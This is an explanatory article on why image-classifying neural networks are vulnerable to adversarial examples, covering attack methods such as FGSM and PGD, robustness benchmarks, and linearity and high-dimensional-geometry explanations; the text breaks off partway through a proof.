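# Why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and whether network architecture is still advancing

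## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic, whose adjustable numbers (the weights) are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The input is usually a photograph. A network that labels photographs correctly nearly all the time will often give a confident wrong label to a copy that looks identical to the original but has small, carefully chosen changes to its pixel values. Researchers have found the same weakness in malware detection, speech recognition and face recognition. Image networks have had this weakness since at least 2013 and still have it in 2026, and researchers don't agree on the explanation.

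### The discovery

Attacks on machine learning are older than the term "adversarial example". *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the e-mails. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was surprising because it showed how little an attacker had to change an input to fool a neural network.

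They posed the search as an optimisation problem: given an image x and a wrong label, find the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to find an approximate answer, which worked for every sample they tried. The networks included small ones for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a much larger network for photographs. In one figure, AlexNet labels randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after changes that a reader can see only when they are magnified. It had labelled all the original photographs correctly.

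The best-known example came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern resembling coloured static, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Each pixel value changed by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that this change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would therefore erase the attack. Researchers today allow larger changes, though still small ones.

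### Classifiers, losses and threat models

A classifier is a function that assigns each input a label. In a neural network classifier, the last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The softmax formula turns these scores into percentages like the panda's 57.7%.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are, given the correct label. It is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the pixels to change the image so that the loss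 rises. Both use the same calculation, so anyone who can train a network can attack it with little compute.

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the assumed limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, a claimed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see its outputs.

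An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The two most common norms are l-infinity and l2. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single pixel value changes. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

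For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) at once. The usual l2 budget on the same images is 0.5, or about 2.3 steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

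Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took the thresholds in *RobustBench* from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A real attacker might rotate the picture or alter its colours, and neither norm describes those changes well.

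Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Robustness is hard to measure mainly because this definition covers every allowed change.

### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for both attacking networks and training robust ones. For an l-infinity budget the update is

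$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the attacker's version after t steps, y the correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, which gives a slope for every pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves by the same small amount α, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one.

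For example, a pixel value might start at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the slope stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the slope changes sign, the value moves in the opposite direction. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) also uses a step of a quarter of the budget, and takes 50 steps from each of five starting points. The panda attack takes only one step, which moves each value by the whole budget.

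Mądry and colleagues gave some reason to trust PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture assumes that the attack can follow the gradient, so PGD can still overestimate robustness when a defence makes the gradient uninformative.

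### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

When an attack finds an allowed change that flips the label, it shows that the network is not robust on that image. But an attack can miss such a change even when one exists, so the share of images that survive an attack can be higher than the true robust accuracy, and never lower. Computing the true figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

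A network can withstand existing attacks and still be far from robust. A training method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. The defence had barely made the network more robust, and the earlier success rate was low because the old attacks were weak.

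Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe one way this happens. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 100%, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the network's answers. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, they found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

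Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth is a black-box attack, so it still works when the gradient is spoiled. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. It cannot replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence.

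RobustBench is the public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and perturbation budgets, and its maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves. A network gets credit for an image only if it classifies it correctly under all four attacks, and if an outside attack lowers the network's score further, the leaderboard lists that score too. The maintainers exclude networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify something, because such designs often make the standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues admit that these exclusions make the leaderboard more reliable but somewhat biased in what it covers. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that it lists no undefended networks for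 comparison, so its table alone does not show how much clean accuracy a defence gives up.

### Proofs, and the Lipschitz constant

Certified robustness gives a lower bound on true robustness. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer on a given input. The simplest kind uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes.

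The function that matters is the margin: the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes,

$$M(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

The margin is positive when the network classifies the input correctly. If the margin at x is m and the margin function has Lipschitz constant L, a change of length d can lower the margin by at most L × d, so no change shorter than m/L can cause a misclassification. For example, if the margin is 3 and the constant is 6, a successful attack must have a length of at least 0.5.

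Many papers give L for the whole list of logits instead of for the margin. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proved that the safe distance in the l2 norm is then m/(√2 L). The √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two logits, which can move in opposite directions.

For an ordinary network this guarantee is nearly useless. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant of each of AlexNet's eight main layers, and those bounds multiply to roughly 790,000. Even a margin of 10 would then rule out only adversarial changes shorter than about 0.00001. Such a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. Because a small bound can rule them out, some designers build networks whose constant is 1 by construction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) warns that this is not enough, because if such a network is trained without regard to the margin, its certificates are correct but close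 to zero.

### What an explanation has to account for

Three types of network recur in the evidence. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it can detect the same pattern at any position. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block learns only a correction to its input. A transformer stacks attention layers, in which each position (such as an image patch or a word) draws information from the others.

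Adversarial examples occur in all of them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) states as a general rule that virtually any correctly classified input has one close by. Much simpler models are vulnerable too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a one-step attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%, though with a large perturbation budget of 0.25. Depth and complexity therefore cannot fully explain the vulnerability.

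Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning an input made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves. They attacked a network trained on the first half and fed the resulting images to other networks.

| Source of the change | Different design, same half: error | Same design, other half: error |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at its original size (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
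| Attack enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% is unimpressive because the second network already got 2.1% of unmodified digits wrong. The 43% is much harder to dismiss because the two networks shared no training images. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) later reported successful attacks on Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose inner workings the attackers could not see. These results would be unlikely if every network had its own random flaws.

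Adversarial perturbations look like noise to a person, but random noise does much less harm. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to some digits that a reader can hardly make them out, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Training on random noise barely protects a network against adversarial examples. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits, and versions trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

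The weakness is hard to remove. By 2020 attackers had broken most proposed defences, and Croce and Hein counted adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current network) among the few that had not been broken. Adversarial training reduces the weakness but does not eliminate it, and *VanillaBench* finds that robust networks are still substantially less accurate than ordinary ones on unperturbed inputs.

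Networks that resist attack make more sense to people. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training made their network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the internal representations of robust networks as closer to human intuition. Nobody had trained these networks to be intelligible, so a theory that treats adversarial examples purely as an accident of geometry still has to explain why robust networks are easier to understand.

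## Are networks fooled because they respond almost linearly to their inputs?

Researchers first suspected that neural networks are fooled because they are too non-linear. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number drawn at random is almost never rational. On this view, a network is a very irregular function with tiny pockets of wrong answers next to every image. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, so many tiny changes to a large input add up to a big change in the output. Their argument describes well how an attack works but doesn't explain why some linear classifiers are easy to attack and others are not.

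### The argument from a linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. The label depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker adds a change η, in which no entry is larger than ε. The new score is

$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + \sum_i w_i\,\eta_i$$

Each term in the sum is at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that maximum by choosing ηᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ). The score then moves by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, which is εmn for n pixel values with an average weight size of m. For a fixed budget ε, the effect on the score therefore grows with n.

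For example, a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size m and the attacker may change each value by one step, or 1/255 of its range. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 150,528 × m/255, or about 590m. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × m/255, or about 1.5m. Random noise does so little harm because an aligned change of the same size moves the score nearly 400 times as far.

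A deep network is not a linear function, so Goodfellow and colleagues approximated its loss by a linear one near the image:

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \eta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the most damaging change:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack used in the panda example. For a two-class linear classifier, it finds the worst allowed change exactly, because the loss always rises as the score moves toward the wrong class.

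Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough range, so the hypothesis has content only if networks stay nearly linear across the whole perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is to be expected because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They also plotted one network's logits as they moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction. The logits followed a few long straight segments, and the labels stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, though the plot covers only one image.

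Their other evidence was that different models make similar mistakes on the same adversarial examples, as they should if networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near stored reference points. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Deeper RBF networks were hard to train, and every version that was non-linear enough to resist the attack fitted even its training data badly.

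### Boundary tilting

A shift of 590m changes the label only if the score was within 590m of the threshold. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that the original score is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the score and the attacker's shift both grow in proportion to n, so a larger image doesn't make the attack easier.

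They tested this on the handwritten 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues had used, enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave more than fifty times as many pixels. For each size, they trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The classifier was no easier to fool on the larger images. At both sizes, they had to change each pixel by about 0.16 of its range on average to make it misclassify 99% of the digits.

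They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also find that image ambiguous. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

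Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and trained two linear classifiers. One was allowed to misclassify some training images and stayed close to the sensible solution. The other had to fit every training image, including the noise. Its weights pointed about 87 degrees away from the line joining the two class averages, and a barely visible, noise-like change could fool it. Both classifiers were linear and had the same training data, so the difference must lie in where they placed their boundaries.

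They call the mechanism boundary tilting. Suppose, for example, that each item has two measurements. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always zero. A classifier with weights (1, 0) labels every item correctly, and so does one with weights (1, 10), because the second weight always multiplies zero. An attacker must change the first measurement by more than 1 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second classifier by changing the second measurement by slightly more than 0.1. The large second weight tilts the boundary close to all the data without affecting accuracy.

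The mechanism still works for real data, which vary at least slightly in most directions. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the direction with less variation changes only 0.2% of the labels, but the typical distance to the boundary falls to about 16% of what it was.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, limits the tilt. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the angle between the classifier and the line joining the class averages from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test accuracy was highest between these extremes, so the most fragile classifiers were not the most accurate. The penalty stopped working when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data first, because rescaling amplified the directions in which the images hardly vary. They hypothesised,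 but did not show, that deep networks fail in the same way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in deep networks. That would help explain why robust networks have more intelligible gradients, since the gradient is roughly perpendicular to the boundary.

### Does a larger image make a network easier to fool?

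The enlarged digits show that image size need not affect a linear classifier's vulnerability, but it does seem to affect that of deep networks. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes, but vulnerability rose with the square root of the number of pixel values.

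Their theory predicts this square root. For a small l-infinity attack, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, the same sum as in the linear argument. Goodfellow and colleagues had treated the average weight size m as fixed. In practice, training starts from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, to keep signal strength steady from layer to layer. The shift εmn then grows with √n instead of n.

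In the photograph example, m would be about 1/388 for a unit connected to every pixel value. The aligned change, which alters each value by a single step, would move the unit's output by about 1.5. That is larger than the original output, which would typically be below 1 with random weights and pixel values between 0 and 1. Tanay and Griffin's objection fails here because random weights don't line up with the image, so the original output does not grow in proportion to n.

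Training could in principle remove the dependence on image size. When each pixel appears k times, a regularised linear classifier can divide its weight among the copies, which leaves the sum of the absolute weights unchanged. That probably explains why the enlarged digits were no easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that ordinary training does not remove the dependence in convolutional networks. Adversarial training with PGD weakened it, and strong enough training eliminated it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

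They also trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and found that the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever method they used. Penalising large gradients gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training. This is the best evidence that a linear approximation explains most of the vulnerability, but only for small attacks. They limited the attacks to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. Their proofs apply to networks at the start of training and do not cover residual connections.

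*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reports experiments on a wider range of image sizes and architectures, and also identifies high input dimension as a fundamental factor in adversarial vulnerability. It leaves open whether the vulnerability comes from the networks themselves or from the geometry of high-dimensional data.

### Steep slopes and straight slopes

Several experiments provide evidence against the idea that linearity makes networks fragile. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for finding every linear piece along a line between two inputs. They rejected the linear hypothesis because they found networks to be less linear in FGSM directions than in random ones. Networks trained for provable robustness were also markedly more linear than ordinary ones, whereas they should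 be less linear if linearity causes fragility. However, neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope, so a network's output may be almost linear along a line that crosses many pieces. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against exact linearity than against the approximate linearity that FGSM needs.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

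$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

CIFAR-10 networks trained adversarially with one or two PGD steps had a γ of around 10 and a robust accuracy of 0% under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Training with too few steps had made the loss jagged, which caused short attacks to fail but did not make the networks robust.

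Both claims about linearity can hold because a slope has a size as well as a degree of constancy. Qin and colleagues proved that

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)| \le |\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

The first term on the right depends on how steep the loss is at the image, and γ depends on how much the slope changes nearby. A network with a straight loss is easy to attack if the loss is steep, which is the case Goodfellow and colleagues described, but robust if the loss is nearly flat.

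A further complication is that Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits, while Qin and colleagues measured the loss. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives the correct class a margin of 10. Its loss there is almost zero and almost flat. If an attack moves the margin to −10, the loss rises to about 10, although the gradient at the original image predicts a rise of less than 0.001. So γ is about 10 even though the score is perfectly linear. A large γ can therefore come from a steep score, and training that reduces γ will tend to flatten the score too.

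This fits a result from Qin and colleagues, who added γ to the training loss as a penalty. A network trained with only two steps to estimate γ, and no separate penalty on the gradient, reached 44.5% robust accuracy, where two-step adversarial training had given 0%. Their full method, local linearity regularisation, penalises both γ and the gradient. On CIFAR-10 it reached 52.8% under their strongest attack, against 49.8% for adversarial training of the same network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 47.0% against 39.7% at a budget of 4/255, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255 it brought no benefit, and both methods reached about 6%.

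### Controlled experiments on the causes

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, changed one suspected cause at a time and measured how well each classifier withstood FGSM. They chose this weak attack because a strong one might have reduced every classifier to the same low score. As a result, a classifier may do well in their tests only because its gradient misleads a one-step attack.

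| Suspected cause | What they changed | Result under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Large linear weights | Strength of the penalty on weights (MNIST) | No consistent effect on accuracy; a stronger penalty lowered confidence |
| Probabilities that must sum to 1 | Gave each class an independent probability (MNIST) | Lower confidence; better accuracy below ε = 0.1, worse above it |
| Both together | Replaced the last layer with one that measures similarity to stored patterns | Higher accuracy and falling confidence as the attack grew |
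| Hard training images | Removed images that ten small networks always misclassified (CIFAR-10) | Higher accuracy than after removing as many random images |
| Number of classes | Trained on two to ten digits (MNIST) | Accuracy fell as classes were added, even with the same total number of images |
| Arrangement of the classes | Trained the same network on three data sets with different spacing between classes | Accuracy was higher when the classes were further apart |

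The penalty on weights comes closest to a test of the linear hypothesis, and it changed the confidence of the mistakes more than their frequency. It mainly makes the score less steep, although Li and colleagues describe it as weakening linearity. The improvement from the new last layer is harder to interpret. That layer uses bell-shaped functions, which become almost flat far from their centres, so FGSM may have had little gradient to follow.

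Li and colleagues tested the effect of how classes are arranged by training the same 50-layer residual network on three sets of images, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the first set, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so two images in different classes could be more alike than two in the same class. The second set used ordinary ImageNet categories. In the third, each class consisted of random pixels within its own band of brightness, which kept the classes far apart. The network was easiest to fool on the editing styles and hardest on the brightness bands, and it became easier to fool when the researchers made the bands overlap. They had matched clean accuracy between the styles and the ImageNet categories, so a harder task alone doesn't explain the difference between those two. As with Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-images,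 the spacing of the data affected how much room the classifier had to place a boundary safely away from the images.

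## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

In 2018 several groups proved that, for some kinds of data, even the best possible classifier will classify some inputs differently after a small change. Their proofs rely on the fact that in a high-dimensional space, any set that fills half the space is close to almost every other point. But the theorems apply only to data far more spread out than photographs seem to be. People also still recognise photographs after the small changes that fool networks, which would be hard to explain if the theorems applied to photographs.

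### Concentration of measure on a sphere

If the southern hemisphere of a globe of radius 1 is painted, extending the paint north by a distance of 0.1 raises the painted share of the surface from 50% to about 55%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and on a sphere in that many dimensions, the same extension leaves less than one part in seven million unpainted.

The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies in a thin band around the equator. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with n coordinates each has a typical size of 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.018 in 3,072. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is usually small. The surface is concentrated in the same way around every other cut through the centre.

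Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. The isoperimetric inequality extends it to sets of any shape. Of all the sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when its edge moves outwards by a given distance. So if tiny scattered patches cover half the sphere, at least as much of the sphere lies within that distance of them as of a hemisphere. The law of robustness, which relates a network's robustness to its size, also uses isoperimetry.

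A classifier divides the sphere into one region per label, and at most one region can cover more than half of it. For any other label, the points outside its region cover at least half the sphere, so nearly every point on the sphere is close to one of them. Unless the label's region is extremely small, nearly every point inside it is therefore close to a point with a different label.

### The theorem and its scale

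Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this argument into a theorem. They assume that the data lie on a unit sphere in n dimensions, that the probability density of each class has an upper limit, and that the classifier gives label c to at most half the sphere. V_c is the peak density of class c divided by the density of a uniform spread. It is 1 for a class that covers the whole sphere evenly, and 1,000 for one that evenly covers a thousandth of it. A random member of class c is then either misclassified or within distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

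$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\right)$$

A point is safe only if it lies more than ε away from every point with another label. The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality to show that such points make up at most a fraction √(π/8) exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. The class can place at most V_c times as much probability on these points as a uniform distribution would.

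For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −15.4 and the exponential term is about 2 in 10 million, which the constant in front lowers to about 1.3 in 10 million. If V_c is 1, practically every point is vulnerable. If V_c is above about 7 million, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. A class reaches that level easily in so many dimensions. For example, V_c would be 2²³, or about 8.4 million, if all members of the class had the same signs in 23 of their 3,072 coordinates and were otherwise evenly spread.

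A distance of 0.1 on the unit sphere is also large by the standards of image attacks. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 27.7, so the equivalent change is about 2.8, more than five times the usual l2 budget. The guarantee is much weaker for changes of the size researchers test.

| Distance on the unit sphere | Equivalent change to a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image | Largest safe share if V_c = 1 | V_c above which the guarantee is empty |
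|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | l2 length 0.5, the usual l2 budget | 38% | 2.6 |
| 0.063 | l2 length 1.74, as when every value moves by 8/255 | 0.15% | about 670 |
| 0.1 | l2 length 2.77, as when every value moves by about 13/255 | 0.000013% | about 7 million |

Pixel values fill a cube rather than the surface of a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube. For an l2 change of 1.74, the theorem gives a nontrivial guarantee as long as the class's peak density is below about two billion times the uniform density.

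The theorem for the cube is very weak for l-infinity changes. Suppose a classifier assigns one label if a particular pixel's value is below 0.5 and another if it is above. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can change the label only if that value is within 8/255 of 0.5. If images were spread evenly over the cube, about 6% of them would meet this condition, however many pixels they had. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets nearly match their bound in this norm, so a better proof could not make the general guarantee much stronger.

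### Which classifiers do the theorems bind?

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a task in which every point's true label is known. The network must classify points by which of two spheres they are on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD but kept each point on its own sphere, so that its true label could not change. The attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

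Their theorem limits the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake. If the classifier has accuracy p on that sphere, the distance is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve needs to include a share p of its area. In 500 dimensions, an accuracy of 99% gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in 10 million only raises it to about 0.23. Among networks with an error rate high enough to measure, the distances were close to the best that the theorem allows.

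This theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. Their small network squares its hidden units, which suits the task. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on only a million points, it had adversarial examples even though it made no mistakes in 20 million tests. Adversarial examples also appeared after 1,000 steps when they started training from a perfect boundary. Training can lower the average loss while increasing the worst-case loss.

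Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to every concentrated space, meaning one where any set with half the probability is close to most of the rest. If a classifier in such a space gets 1% of inputs wrong, at least half of all inputs are near an error. Because that half is in turn close to most of the rest, nearly all inputs are near an error. Inputs made of n independent parts form one such space, and an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of those parts. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs form a concentrated space.

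Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption that is closer to real images. They suppose that a generator turns a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image, and that a small change to the list makes only a small change to the image. If L is the generator's Lipschitz constant and no label covers more than half the images, the share of images within η of one with a different label is at least

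$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\eta^2}{2L^2}\right)$$

At η = 2L this is 83%. An image's length is about √d once the data have been rescaled to match the lists. With L = 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of that length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The theorem is therefore worrying only if images vary in thousands of independent ways and the generator is smooth.

The same assumption would also explain transfer. Fawzi and colleagues prove that when two classifiers disagree on a share δ of images, the same small change to an image can still often alter both their answers. The guaranteed share of images where this happens is only 2δ lower than for a single classifier.

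*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes between theorems that derive adversarial examples from ordinary test error and theorems that apply to every classifier. The four theorems above include both kinds.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Classifiers it binds | Change as a share of the input's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over two concentric spheres | Those with some error | About 1/√n |
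| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Those with some error | About 1/√n in the standard cases |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density on a sphere or cube below a fixed limit | All | A few times 1/√n on the sphere if V_c is small |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with d random inputs | All | About 2L/√d |

The theorems that apply to every classifier do so partly because they define adversarial examples more broadly. Shafahi et al. and Fawzi et al. count any small change that alters the classifier's label, even if the new label is correct. Suppose the two true classes were the two halves of a high-dimensional sphere. Nearly every point would be close to the border, and a small step would move it into the other class. A perfect classifier and a person would both change their answers, so this isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

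### Networks with random weights

Another series of theorems makes assumptions about the network instead of the data. They apply to a fixed input and a network with random weights, as it has before training. The first, from 2020, covered networks in which every unit connects to the whole previous layer and the layers get steadily narrower. Later proofs removed the condition on width.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, extended the results to convolutional networks by applying isoperimetry to rotations. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same statistical effect as drawing new weights. If the network's output is positive for a fair share of the rotated inputs and negative for another, nearly every rotated input is close to inputs of both kinds. The proof covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth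 but gives no method for finding the adversarial change.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step flips the sign of the network's output with a probability of at least 95%, and that the length of this step does not grow with the number of input values. An input of N values has a length of around √N if most of the values are well away from zero, so the step is about 1/√N of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture. For 3,072 values, 1/√N is 1.8%.

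The proof is easiest to follow for an attacker who walks downhill continuously from a positive output. With high probability, three things are true of a random network:

- The output is at most a.
- The gradient has a length of at least C.
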